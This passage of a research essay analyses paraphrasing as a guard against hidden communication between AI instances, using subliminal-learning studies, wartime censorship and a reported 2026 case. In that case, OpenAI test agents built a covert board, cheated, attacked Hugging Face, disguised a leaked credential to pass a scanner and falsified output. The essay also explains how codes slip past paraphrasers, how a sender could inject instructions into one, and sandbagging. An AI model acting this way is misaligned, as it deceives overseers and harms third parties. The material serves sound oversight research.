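Mixing in text from other sources diluted the teacher's influence in several experiments. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the student's preference rose with the share of biased lists in the mixture. When Prasanna and colleagues replaced up to 20 percent of the teacher's text with text from the unbiased student, the preference fell, but so did the gain in mathematics.

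*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which diluting the training data caused a trait to pass to the student. The teacher was instructed to answer in German, but its number lists contained no German words. The prompts for these lists all shared a recognizable feature. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added many more lists from a neutral teacher, generated from prompts without the feature, the student answered in German to 72 percent of prompts with the feature and none without it.

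Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists helped by showing the number task without the trait. In the biased lists alone, the feature and the task always occur together, so training cannot separate their links to the trait. Adding clean lists makes the feature the better predictor. When the researchers removed the feature, dilution no longer produced the effect. A company that tested the biased lists separately would have found nothing wrong with them, because the trait appeared only after mixing.

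### Changing how the student trains

Prasanna and colleagues reduced the preference from 34 to 2 percent without rewording the teacher's examples. They showed the student 1,000 examples sixteen times each, instead of 16,000 examples once, and its accuracy in mathematics did not fall. They suspect that the student memorized particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern behind them, but are unsure whether this would work for more complex traits.

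Yanagisawa and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training and then fades. With mathematical solutions as the training text, the penalty cut the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 points to 0.9, while accuracy rose by 22.2 points instead of 23. A penalty applied late in training worked less well. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) limited the student's movement in the direction of one known trait, which cut the transfer of malicious responses from about 30 to 6 percent.

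Liu's method requires the developer to know the trait. Egan and colleagues say this of all existing defences, but it isn't true of repeating fewer examples or penalizing early change. They looked for an unknown trait by training copies of one model on several kinds of text from the same teacher. Skills should change each copy differently, whereas a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change them all in much the same way. They isolated this common change and exaggerated it until the model mentioned the hidden animal in answers about other subjects. The calculation always produces some common change, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to read the resulting answers and decide whether there is anything to remove.

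## Observations of deployed AI agents

In the experiments on codes, watermarks and training data, researchers decided what the sender should hide or pass on. There is much less evidence about what AI agents tell each other when nobody has asked them to communicate. The largest public case happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The agents were only loosely deployed, because they were taking an internal cybersecurity test rather than serving customers. But the test wasn't about communication, and no experimenter had told them to exchange messages.

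### A board nobody planned

The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organization that tests AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a co-author of the 2023 paraphrasing experiments. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a place on an internal server where they could leave each other text. Between July 8 and July 13 they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one unreleased model.

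Most early traffic was about solving the test or cheating on it. By the afternoon of July 11, roughly 60 percent of traffic was about the attack, which the agents hoped would reveal how the test's scoring program worked. METR classed about 37,400 messages as information or ideas, 19,300 as questions or requests and 6,700 as results. In another 3,800, agents coordinated the work, for example by claiming a job or telling others to stop.

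### Readable, but not easy to follow

The board was a covert channel, because nobody had designed the server to carry messages between agents. One agent called it "a covert mailbox among agents" in its written reasoning. But the messages weren't hidden in innocent-looking text, and most were in clipped English. The first gave a task number and asked for help, ending with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent wanted ideas because the program it was working on discarded the output the agent needed before any other part of the program could use, or "consume", that output.

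According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents had been leaving each other notes since May, at first as ordinary text in files. One agent asked for a missing file and added "upload if found!" By July they were writing notes in folder names, where space was limited, which probably explains why these notes were so terse.

METR's investigators often needed a lot of context to understand a message, and they could not decipher a few phrases at all. The agents had developed a jargon. For example, they called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the answer to its task in a way that it expected the scoring program to penalize. Other agents often seemed to understand messages that looked too short to make sense. METR suggests that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, but it did not test this explanation.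 Similarly, related models settled on the same options in Aharon and colleagues' coordination experiment.

Even so, the copies had to explain new conventions to each other. On July 9 one agent created a folder as its personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody posted there. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and told others how to use its inbox. Within minutes it tried to leave a reply in a colleague's inbox, which did not exist yet. Inboxes spread over the following hours as agents read about them or copied what they saw. An overseer who read the board could have learned the convention in the same way, which would not be true of a code that every copy knew from the start.

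### Files, ciphers and signatures

Fragments of files made up 87 percent of the entries that METR examined. Agents usually compressed a file, encoded it as text with a standard method called base64, and posted it in hundreds or thousands of pieces. Anyone can decode this text with ordinary software, although it looks encrypted. METR decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified.

METR prints one fragment with 180 characters of data, enough for 1,080 bits at six bits per character. Paraphrased prose would need 360 kilobytes to carry the same data at 3 bits per kilobyte, a rate Roger and Greenblatt found hard to exceed. Because the agents could send this much data openly, they had no practical reason to hide bits in their choice of words.

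Some of the traffic was encrypted but not hidden. METR's list of file types includes 28 files in a format that encryption software produces, but METR does not discuss what they contained. OpenAI describes an agent that encrypted a private archive from Hugging Face and posted it in five parts on a public page.

On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. A digital signature is valid only for the exact text the sender signed, so a paraphrased message would fail the check. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

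The signatures could also have carried hidden data. Each was a string of 86 seemingly random characters, which no rewriter can reword. At the rate Metere's filter applies to such characters, each signature would count as up to 516 hidden bits.

### What a paraphraser would have changed

OpenAI wrote in a post about the incident that it wants most agents in training and testing to remain isolated. For some tasks it turns on "multi-agent" features, which let a model hand work to other agents that can communicate with each other. A paraphraser on that approved channel would not have processed any of the board's messages, because the agents did not send them through it. The 1965 censorship manual warned of this kind of evasion.

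The approved channel may have contributed to the problem. OpenAI believes that models learned from using it that working with other agents is useful, and then sometimes improvised a channel when the approved one was unavailable. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

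A paraphraser on the board would have made little difference to the conversation. It could have turned the first message into "I need a suggestion because nothing uses the output", and the other agents would still have received the same request. The messages were dangerous because of what they openly said, and a good paraphrase preserves that. The paraphraser would also have had to copy task numbers exactly, and a six-digit number can carry up to 20 bits, or 9.8 bits if software first checks that it matches one of the test's 898 tasks.

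The files were more vulnerable, because changing a single character can corrupt a compressed file. Redaction could have gone further and deleted every block of seemingly random characters, along with the Hugging Face credentials that one agent posted for the others. But a filter can delete only the credentials it recognizes. When an automatic scanner rejected files containing a credential, one agent proposed in its reasoning to disguise part of the credential.

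### Who was reading

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the board before the attack. According to the company's report, an internal team saw an agent using it around May 26. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. They advised that the test could continue. Another alert followed on July 5, after heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, but agents were posting again by July 8. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or how much the messages mattered.

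The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, after the attack was over. The next day OpenAI linked its agents to a break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16. All of these alerts came from network or server activity, and none came from anyone reading the messages. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but this is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight.

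METR worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. To check that the transcripts were nearly complete, it picked 100 messages at random. It traced 93 to the exact step where an agent wrote the message, and six more to a probable author.

Open messages are easier to find in these records than hidden ones. Agents began their posts with the letters "zz". METR and an OpenAI researcher also checked the nearly 19 million entries without those letters and saw nothing that looked like intentional communication, but a steganographic message would not look like intentional communication either. METR searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including tampering, deceiving people and using other channels, but none of these searches tested whether a message's wording carried a second message.

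The agents' reasoning is stronger evidence against a deliberate code. In it, they openly discussed cheating and getting past automatic checks, so an agent that planned a code would probably have written about that too. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents reasoned about hiding from people.

In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded output, apparently as small tests. The transcripts were also far too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, though the same model was behind about 5 percent of the attackers. METR saw no specific case of the model lying about the transcripts, but could not rule it out.

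### The search for a hidden code

Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes another board, made up of more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Two outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized agent activity. They linked them to OpenAI partly through account names and repeated visits by the company's employees. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, an agent posted a message to others that read "If this page vanishes, try" and named another page. As with the folder names, strangers could read the text once they found it.

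Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) describes research from a laboratory called Emergence, which found that agents built on several companies' models had developed shared slang without being instructed to. The headline suggests something closer to steganography, but slang can be obscure without hiding a second message, and a paraphraser with enough context could put it into plain words.

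Models can hide messages when asked. Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026), an Arabic news report, describes an October experiment in which one copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 hid 50 short messages in pictures and another copy recovered 39. The researchers stressed that this did not show models doing so spontaneously. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* covers another October disclosure, in which OpenAI's testers asked agents in separate sandboxes to communicate and the agents did so through shared hardware. A paraphraser would not affect that channel, because it carries no text.

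Neither these accounts nor the news coverage of the subject in autumn 2026 appears to contain a confirmed case of deployed instances hiding messages to each other in innocent-looking text. This lack of public evidence reveals little about how often such signalling happens. In December, *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) still treated hidden reasoning within a single model as an ability to test for.

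In public accounts of these cases, there is also no developer that says it rewrites text passed between instances in its products. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes tighter network limits, stronger sandboxes, wider monitoring of agents' reasoning, and training to help agents resist messages from unverified channels. The plan does not mention paraphrasing, which is consistent with the incident because the agents had bypassed the approved channel. OpenAI or other developers could still paraphrase such text elsewhere without announcing it.

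### Who controls the record

The public knows about very few incidents, and much of what it knows comes from the companies involved. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR writes that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

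Companies also largely control when the public hears about a case. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI first described the May notes at a conference in August. Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks before the outside researchers found it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

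Both boards had effects that people could notice, such as an overloaded server, a break-in at another company or thousands of edits on a public website. Like the coded letters that wartime examiners approved as harmless, three bits passed between two instances in the wording of a routine progress report would leave no incident for anyone to notice.

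## What denial costs in labour, delay, quality and lost evidence

Denying a channel means processing every message, including the innocent ones. In the wartime offices, the main burden was labour. A paraphraser saves nearly all of that labour, but it can damage the text and erase evidence against the sender.

### Six minutes a letter

In their 1965 manual, the Departments of the Army, the Navy, and the Air Force told planners to assume that one examiner could handle 80 pieces of personal mail, 200 cablegrams or 25 telephone calls in an eight-hour shift. That allows six minutes for a letter, a little under two and a half for a cable and about nineteen for a call. The chapter on cables gives a range of 200 to 300 a shift, depending on how complex the cables are and how experienced the censor is.

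*MID Establishes Censorship School* (Stewart, 2022), by the command historian of the US Army Intelligence Center of Excellence, gives the weekly workload of the US Office of Censorship in 1942.

| Traffic | Items a week (1942) | Items per shift (1965) | Shifts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 1,000,000 | 80 | 12,500 |
| Cables and telegrams | 350,000 | 200 | 1,750 |
| International telephone calls | 25,000 | 25 | 1,000 |
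| Total | | | 15,250 |

The rates date from 23 years after the volumes, so the total is only a rough guide to the scale of the work. If each examiner worked five shifts a week, the work would take 3,050 examiners, 2,500 of them for the mail. By March 1942 the Office already had about 10,000 postal censors, four times the estimate for mail. Some of them presumably sorted mail, checked watch lists or supervised others. New examiners were probably also slower than the manual's rates, since according to McDaniel their training lasted hardly more than a week.

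McDaniel, drawing on the Office's official report of 1945, writes that more than a million letters a day passed through the postal stations and that the censors did not read them all. Reading a million letters a day, seven days a week, would have taken 17,500 examiners at the 1965 rate, but the entire Office had only 14,462 employees at its peak in February 1943. Stewart's figure of a million a week therefore looks like the number of letters the censors actually read, perhaps one in seven of those that passed through.

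New Zealand's postal censors also had to be selective. Combs (1945), reporting for a committee on the censorship, explained that examining every private letter would need a much larger staff. The censors concentrated on airmail and on the letters of foreigners living in the country.

The American army in France tried to save specialist labour by making each unit's officers read their own men's letters. The Base Censor's Office in Paris, which supervised them, reported in 1919 that many officers disliked this extra work. Some tried to get out of it by sending the whole unit's mail to Paris in the blue envelopes that the army issued for private letters. In the late summer of 1918 the Paris staff struggled even to move the sacks through the building, and neglected the checks on letters that unit officers had already passed.

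AI instances can produce far more text than such an office could read. Two instances that exchange a thousand messages a day would need five examiners at the cable rate. The more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents posted on their improvised board in July 2026 would have taken 350 shifts, even if every item had been as easy to read as a cable. A paraphraser can rewrite every message, so the company doesn't have to choose in advance which ones to examine.

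### The price of a second model

According to Roger and Greenblatt, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase everything GPT-4 wrote added about 5 percent to the price in October 2023. The delay was a bigger problem because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4, so paraphrasing made users wait 50 percent longer.

Those models and prices are out of date, but the same calculation works for others. If the paraphraser writes about as much text as the sender and is k times as fast, it adds 1/k of the sender's writing time, so a model ten times as fast adds 10 percent. Using a second copy of the sender as the paraphraser would double the time and roughly double the price. A stronger paraphraser may preserve more of the meaning, but it will usually be slower and more expensive.

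Heavier methods can be much slower, like the DIPPER rewrites that took more than three minutes per document.

### Forty-eight hours

The Department of the Army's *Armed Forces Censorship (Army)* (1955), a manual covering the mail of soldiers and the civilians accompanying them, allowed censors to hold a communication for at most 48 hours. The manual gives morale as the reason, since troops depend on quick mail. Censors could hold a communication longer if they knew or suspected that it broke the rules, and a commander could order them to impound everything leaving an area, for instance before a surprise attack.

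The Base Censor's Office had a stricter rule in the First World War and normally forwarded mail within 24 hours, or sometimes 48 if it was in a foreign language. Its staff still saw letters postmarked two weeks or more after the dates their writers had put on them. They blamed the delay on the unit officers who read the letters first and on the journey to the nearest army post office. Limiting one censor's handling time therefore does not guarantee how quickly a letter arrives.

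Under the 1965 manual, postal stations checked for delays by sending "controlled" letters to the examining sections at irregular intervals. The stations could also have put codes in some of these letters to test whether examiners detected them, but the manual describes the letters only as a check on delay.

Delays add up when each message answers the last, as they do when messages are released at a fixed pace. If a censor holds every letter for 48 hours, an exchange of 100 letters takes 200 days longer. The total delay is much smaller when messages don't depend on each other. If sixty AI instances report at the same moment, a company can paraphrase their reports in parallel, and the instance that reads them waits only slightly longer than it would for one report.

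### How much quality is lost

In Roger and Greenblatt's experiment, paraphrasing lowered the judge's score on open-ended requests by 8 percent, whether the original came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. On mathematical explanations, the drop was very small compared with the gap between the two models. But the judge scored only how good the explanations looked, so a paraphrase that introduced a wrong figure might have lost few points.

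In the 2026 experiments, losses were more serious where somebody checked the details. Aggressive paraphrasing damaged about one loan summary in six, Tailor's agents completed fewer tasks exactly as required than with a fixed format, and the student model that learned from paraphrases of whole answers missed much of the mathematics. These experiments measured different things, so their results can't sensibly be averaged, but a company that planned for an 8 percent loss would still be taking a risk with work that depends on exact details.

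Anthropic's test for hidden reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6 can also measure the performance lost by paraphrasing reasoning before training. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse on new problems than the copy trained on the original reasoning, the difference is the loss, whatever the paraphraser removed. The test doesn't measure the loss to a reader who needs the exact wording.

### When the exact words matter

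Roger and Greenblatt expected paraphrasing to hurt poetry and edits meant to make a text clearer. They thought the loss would probably be negligible in programming, planning, mathematics, medicine and law, where people mainly use a large model for insights it can state plainly. This seems right for an explanation of a bug, but not for the corrected program, which may stop working if a paraphraser renames a variable in one line and not in the next. They also warn that code could be harder to paraphrase than the texts they tested.

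Mathematics has the same division between explanation and product. "Every lock has a key that opens it" and "there is a key that opens every lock" use nearly the same words, but the second is a much stronger claim, and a proof of the first doesn't prove it. In a contract, replacing "shall" with "may" can turn a duty into an option, and rewording a quotation turns it into a paraphrase.

American cable censors faced a similar difficulty in 1942. Paraphrasing a message was one of eight actions McDaniel lists as open to them. But certain banks and other businesses put a "test word" at the beginning or end of a cable so that the receiver could check that it was genuine. A censor who carelessly reworded such a cable could have made a real payment order look like a forgery. The Office of Censorship allowed test words, and let firms write in any of nine commercial codes if they named the code at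 the start of each cable, because the war effort needed trade to continue.

An exception gives the sender a choice that the censor has agreed not to change. A firm that could use any of the nine codes for the same message could convey up to 3.2 bits through its choice of code alone. The censors could have removed those bits by translating every cable into one code before transmission, but this would have taken more labour.

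When the censors saw no safe way to make an exception, they could ban a type of message altogether. On August 31, 1943, the American and British offices announced a ban on cabled orders for flowers between the United States and Europe, because a spy could use the kind, number or colour of the flowers as a code. If a florist offers six kinds of flower in four colours and sells up to a dozen stems, a customer can place 288 different orders, enough to carry about 8 bits. Rewording an order wouldn't have removed the code, since the florist has to know what to deliver. The ban closed this channel, but it also stopped genuine orders.

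Redaction can also make a document useless. The 1965 manual let postal examiners cut a few words or short phrases from a letter, but they had to stop the whole letter if the cuts would make it unintelligible. They could not cut money orders, legal documents, bonds or certificates if that would invalidate them. These rules describe the damage but don't measure it. Roger and Greenblatt's scores don't isolate the effect of deletion either, because their context-aware paraphraser deleted irrelevant material and reworded the rest in one step.

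A company could handle some of these cases without a general exemption. For a quotation, the sender could give only the document and line numbers, and software could copy the passage from the source. The sender then can't change the wording or punctuation, although choosing one of 1,000 sentences to quote still carries about 10 bits. For code, an automatic formatter can standardize the layout and rename variables consistently. An exempt block that accepts anything the sender types is much less safe, as is the free comment field on a fixed report.

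### Evidence in the original

In February 1942, American censors intercepted a letter from New York to a suspicious address in Bilbao and found a message in invisible ink. In McDaniel's account, the Office then spent two months watching the writer's mail, which he sent under the names Fred Lewis and Fred Sloane. In April he announced, again in invisible ink, that he was suspending his work. He had also written to an address in Portugal, so the FBI compared his handwriting with the baggage declarations of passengers who had come from there. It matched the handwriting of Ernest Lehmitz, who ran a boarding house on Staten Island and hoped to pick up shipping news from the sailors who stayed with him. The FBI watched him for more than a year before arresting him in June 1943, and a court sentenced him to thirty years in prison.

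A censor who sent on a typed paraphrase of the first letter would have stopped the secret message from reaching its reader. If he had then thrown the original away, he would have lost the ink and the handwriting as evidence. Photographing the letter, as the V-Mail laboratories did, would have preserved the handwriting but probably not the ink.

Evidence can also lie outside the text. In January 1942 a woman in Seattle gave the FBI a letter that the Argentine post office had returned to her as undeliverable, although she had never written it. The letter mentioned a broken doll in a grass skirt and asked for repairs by the first week of February. The Office checked other mail to the same address in Buenos Aires and found more letters about dolls. The case ended in a prison sentence for Velvalee Dickinson, a New York doll dealer. The false return address did more to expose the scheme than the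 wording. A paraphrase would have kept the doll, the damage and the date, so the coded message would probably still have got through.

Unlike the cable offices, which kept their originals, postal examiners under the 1965 manual burned the pieces they cut out of letters. This stopped anyone from recovering the forbidden words, but it also destroyed the evidence. An examiner who wanted a record had to have the letter photographed first and certify on the back that the copy was true.

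A company that paraphrases messages between AI instances needs little storage to keep every original. A thousand 4-kilobyte messages a day add up to about 1.5 gigabytes a year. The company would also need to record each message's sender, time, model and prompt, because an investigator can't reconstruct the model's word probabilities without the model and the prompt.

The originals are especially valuable for finding weak statistical codes. In the earlier example, where paraphrasing reduced a watermark's share of green tokens from 50 to 30 percent, an investigator with only the paraphrases would need 25 times as much text to detect it. The company has to keep the archive of originals away from the receiving instance, which could otherwise read the original wording. Training a later model on the archive may also pass on whatever the paraphraser was supposed to remove.

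Somebody then has to investigate what the archive reveals, and much of it will be innocent. Many American boys in the Second World War sent each other club messages in homemade invisible ink. McDaniel writes that the censors couldn't distinguish these from a spy's letters, since both used things like fruit juice and vinegar, so they had to have every case investigated. FBI agents had to explain to parents why their sons must stop. A censor who only wanted to deny the channel could have avoided these visits by destroying the ink on every letter without learning who had used it.

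### Stopping a message or learning from it

Wartime censorship was also a way of collecting intelligence. *Informing the Public*, a chapter on American information policy in the war, lists two main objectives for the Office of Censorship: to stop information that could help the enemy, and to gather information from the traffic on subjects such as enemy shipping, sources of war materials and financial transactions. The 1955 army manual gives the same two aims in the same order, while the 1965 manual for occupied territory puts gathering information first.

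A telephone censor had to decide whether to interrupt a call while people were talking. The 1965 manual told him to weigh the security gained by interrupting against what he might learn by letting the call go on. If possible, he was to use a key that cut out a few words, because announcing himself would warn the callers. His decision was final, whereas a supervisor could still review a cable before it went out. On calls that only passed through the territory, the censor was to keep his presence secret and cut the line only if security required it.

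The manual warned about severe restrictions partly because censors would lose valuable intelligence when people switched to clandestine channels from ones the censors could read. It advised making communication as easy as possible once an occupied area was stable enough to reopen mail with the outside world, because the letters would contain political and economic information useful to the occupiers.

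Even people who don't want to help an enemy may try to get around a censor. The Base Censor's Office found relatively few attempts to pass military information to the Germans, but many by soldiers who wanted to tell their families where they were. The men didn't seriously object to a stranger in Paris reading their letters, but they strongly disliked their own officers doing it, so some made imitation blue envelopes. One engineer unit with access to a printing plant produced a large supply, which the censors discovered because the sergeant in charge had printed his own countersignature and his correspondent's name on a few.

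An overseer of AI instances can read the original messages and deliver only paraphrases, so paraphrasing need not lose any evidence as long as the instances keep using the channel. OpenAI's 2026 account gives some reason to doubt that they always will, because the agents it describes sometimes improvised a channel when the approved one was unavailable. Those agents had lost the approved channel, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about how agents would treat a channel that stays open but rewords their messages. Still, an agent that has to pass on an exact file name has an innocent reason to look for another route if the paraphraser keeps changing the name.

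## Whether the censor can be trusted

Under the Department of the Army's 1955 manual, an examiner who had searched a soldier's parcel repacked the articles in a different order, so that their arrangement could not carry a code. Eight articles can be packed in 40,320 orders, enough to encode 15.3 bits. Repacking stops the sender from using the order to carry a code, but lets the examiner use it for a code of his own. A paraphraser can do the same through its choice of synonyms. A censor can also recognize the sender's code and preserve it, or tell someone else what he has read.

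### Who may read the mail

Armies needed censors who knew the enemy's language, and the people who knew it best were often the enemy's own citizens. In their 1965 manual for occupied territory, the Departments of the Army, the Navy, and the Air Force warned that an area might need hundreds of foreign employees, and they matched the work to the worker's nationality.

| Worker | Permitted work | Condition |
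|---|---|---|
| US military personnel | Any suitable post, including supervising civilians | None by nationality |
| US civilians | Usually advisory or supervisory posts | The post does not need a soldier |
| Allied civilians | Examiners, clerks and other routine jobs | Employing US civilians is not feasible |
| Neutral civilians | The same as allied civilians | They meet the censorship's security criteria |
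| Enemy civilians | Examiners, translators and interpreters | Hostilities with their country have completely ended, or the office cannot work without their language |

Enemy civilians also needed a security clearance and worked under strict supervision. The local military command checked applicants, and each censorship headquarters had a security officer who kept in touch with counterintelligence. An office can check an applicant's nationality quickly, though it is only a rough guide to loyalty.

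An examiner could pass a letter on his own authority, but any other action needed someone else's approval. This rule protected innocent writers from an overzealous examiner, but it was little use against a disloyal one, who would want to pass the coded letters.

### Stamps and second readings

The 1955 manual on soldiers' mail made it possible to trace a letter to the person who had passed it. Each examiner in an area censorship office marked the envelopes he passed with his own numbered stamp. He had to report a lost stamp immediately, and both parties signed a record when a stamp changed hands. If he borrowed a colleague's stamp, he added his initials, and he could not stamp his own letters.

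Officers in each unit read their men's mail before it reached the area office. One officer kept the unit's stamp, and the others signed the envelopes they had approved and passed them to him for stamping. Officers normally sealed their own letters and sent them to the area office, so they did not have to censor one another.

The area office then reread a sample of each unit's mail on dates that the manual told it to keep secret from the unit. Inside the office, senior supervisors reread some of the examiners' work. Censors at both levels were not allowed to mark or write on a letter unless their duties required it, a rule that would also have barred them from adding coded messages of their own. If an envelope contained money, a second examiner had to watch the first put the money back and seal the envelope, but examiners handled the text of letters without such a witness.

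The office stored the letters it stopped. It sent the rest on to their addressees and photographed them only if an examiner saw a reason to. Anyone investigating a disloyal examiner would therefore have found good records of what he stopped but very little about what he let through.

### One reader at Fort Lincoln

*Return to Sender* (Fiset, 2001) describes a case in which censorship depended almost entirely on one reader. In 1941, before the United States entered the war, the U.S. Immigration and Naturalization Service held German ships' crews at Fort Lincoln in North Dakota. The inspector in charge, A. S. Hudson, worried about their Nazi sympathies and asked for an intelligence officer who spoke German. The Service sent M. A. Gerspacher, a naturalized German, with orders to read the detainees' mail discreetly. Fiset considers the practice illegal.

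By the end of August, Gerspacher was opening the incoming mail of four detainees and the outgoing mail of four others. Hudson's superiors wanted more, and told him to have Gerspacher read as much as possible, sample every detainee's letters, and pass on translations of anything that seemed to concern espionage or sabotage. The Service would use the results to decide whether to hire more German-speaking censors.

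Fiset reports nothing to suggest that Gerspacher was disloyal, but under this arrangement his superiors had little chance of noticing if he had been. They could count the letters he opened, but they learned their contents mainly from the translations he chose to make. If he had held back an incriminating letter, the mail would have looked harmless, and his superiors would have had less reason to hire a second reader who might have caught him.

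After Pearl Harbor, the government had trouble finding people to read Japanese. Most people fluent in it were Japanese immigrants, whom the law now classed as enemy aliens, and few of their American-born children could read or write it. Recruiters filled most of the posts with Koreans living in the United States, who had learned Japanese under Japan's occupation of their country and presumably had little sympathy with its aims. But even an honest specialist could hold up the mail. One internee, Iwao Matsushita, explained in a letter, "As the Japanese censor is away again I write this in English."

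### A spy in the censor's office

The best-known disloyal censor is Julius Silber, a German who worked in the British postal censorship from 1914 to 1919. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Spy Who Was Never Caught*, a review of a book about him, he posed as a French Canadian and sent information to Germany. He had already worked for the British as an interpreter and mail censor during the Boer War, which must have counted in his favour. Papers Past's *Clever German Spy*, a 1933 newspaper report on his memoirs, says he entered the censorship without much difficulty, first in London and later in Liverpool.

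The British learned of his spying only because he published a book about it after the war. His own account is therefore the main evidence, and he had good reason to exaggerate his success. Still, it is hard to see how the office would have discovered a censor who passed on what he had read and otherwise did his work normally, so the number of known cases is probably a poor guide to the total.

Carelessness is better documented, for example in the complaints about American unit officers who sent their men's mail to Paris unread. The false alarm over the telegram to Basel showed that an odd pattern in a rewritten message is not enough to prove misconduct by the person who rewrote it.

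### Too weak to read the code

A company can't vet a model by nationality, and a model's assurances of its own loyalty are weak evidence. Roger and Greenblatt instead base trust on incapacity. They want a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden message and carry it into the new wording, so that it couldn't help the sender even if it were disloyal. This is attractive because a company can test a model's abilities more easily than its loyalty.

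However, a paraphraser can pass on a coded message without being able to decode it. In the loan experiment of Anwar and colleagues, honest paraphrasers with no information about the code still preserved the slant that revealed an applicant's nationality. In one of Roger and Greenblatt's codes, the sender turns 30 bits into six characters and works them into its answer, usually as an invented acronym or name. A weak paraphraser may be unable to tell whether the acronym is real. Leaving it alone lets all 30 bits through, but changing it may corrupt the name of a real organization.

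Training can also teach a model to use a code it was previously too weak to use. Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-3.5-Turbo as their trusted paraphraser, but elsewhere in the study they trained copies of it to use a code. The code had eighteen opening sentences, one for each possible election year, so the choice of opening could carry up to 4.2 bits. After training on 2,000 examples, the copies used the code accurately in four of six runs. One of the codes in the main experiment was almost the same, with sixteen openings, but the paraphraser had not been trained to use it. A company that certifies a model as too weak to use such codes therefore can't rely on that certification after further training.

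That conflicts with their proposal to train the paraphraser against a particular sender. Anwar and colleagues' paraphraser learned through training to translate code words into plain language. A model that can translate a code can presumably also preserve it, so the company has to trust that training gave the model the right aims. If the training examples come from the sender, they may also pass on the sender's traits to the paraphraser, as in the subliminal learning experiments.

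A weak model may also be easier to fool. The sender could put an instruction to the paraphraser in the message itself, whereas a spy would have had to meet a human censor to bribe him. For example, the sender could claim that the next paragraph is a legal quotation and must be copied word for word. Roger and Greenblatt's tests did not cover such jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its instructions.

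The company also has to be sure that the weakness is genuine, since a capable model could do badly in a test on purpose. Using a very small model would make this implausible, but such a model would do more damage to the text it rewrites, especially as senders improve.

### Using a copy of the sender

A second copy of the sender would understand the text as well as the sender did. It might also be unusually good at spotting codes meant for another copy. The rough formula from the 2023 experiment, n × q × (1 − q), assumes that the receiver and the paraphraser notice hidden strings independently, each with probability q. If their successes are correlated, with ρ running from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, the average that gets through is

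n × q × (1 − q) × (1 − ρ)

If the paraphraser and the receiver each notice a 30-bit string nine times in ten, an average of 2.7 bits gets through when they notice independently, and 0.54 bits when the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.8. A paraphraser that notices exactly what the receiver notices would let nothing through.

All this assumes that the copy removes what it notices. If it sides with the sender, the receiver gets the string nine times in ten, an average of 27 bits. Suppose there is a probability d that it will do so. The expected leak is then

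(1 − d) × 0.54 + d × 27

This exceeds 2.7 bits once d is above about 8 percent. On these invented figures, a company that thought the risk was lower would do better with the copy than with an honest paraphraser whose successes were independent of the receiver's. But an average describes this risk poorly, because a copy that is willing to help the sender once will probably do so whenever the same situation arises. An unlucky company would therefore lose nearly every string.

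Human conspirators who have not agreed on a code beforehand have to send it past the censor. The Department of the Army's 1955 manual gives the invented example of a soldier on a troopship who writes to his wife that "Ruth" will mean Australia. The censor stops that letter but passes a later one saying he had a date with Ruth, and his wife writes back to ask who Ruth is. Copies of one model may be able to settle on the same code without first sending each other an explanation of it, and a censor that is another copy may arrive at it too.

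A company may rely on a related model because there is too much text for people to read, as METR did when it analyzed the transcripts of OpenAI's agents. This gives weaker assurance than a reviewer with no connection to the agents would.

### Another developer's model, or a fixed program

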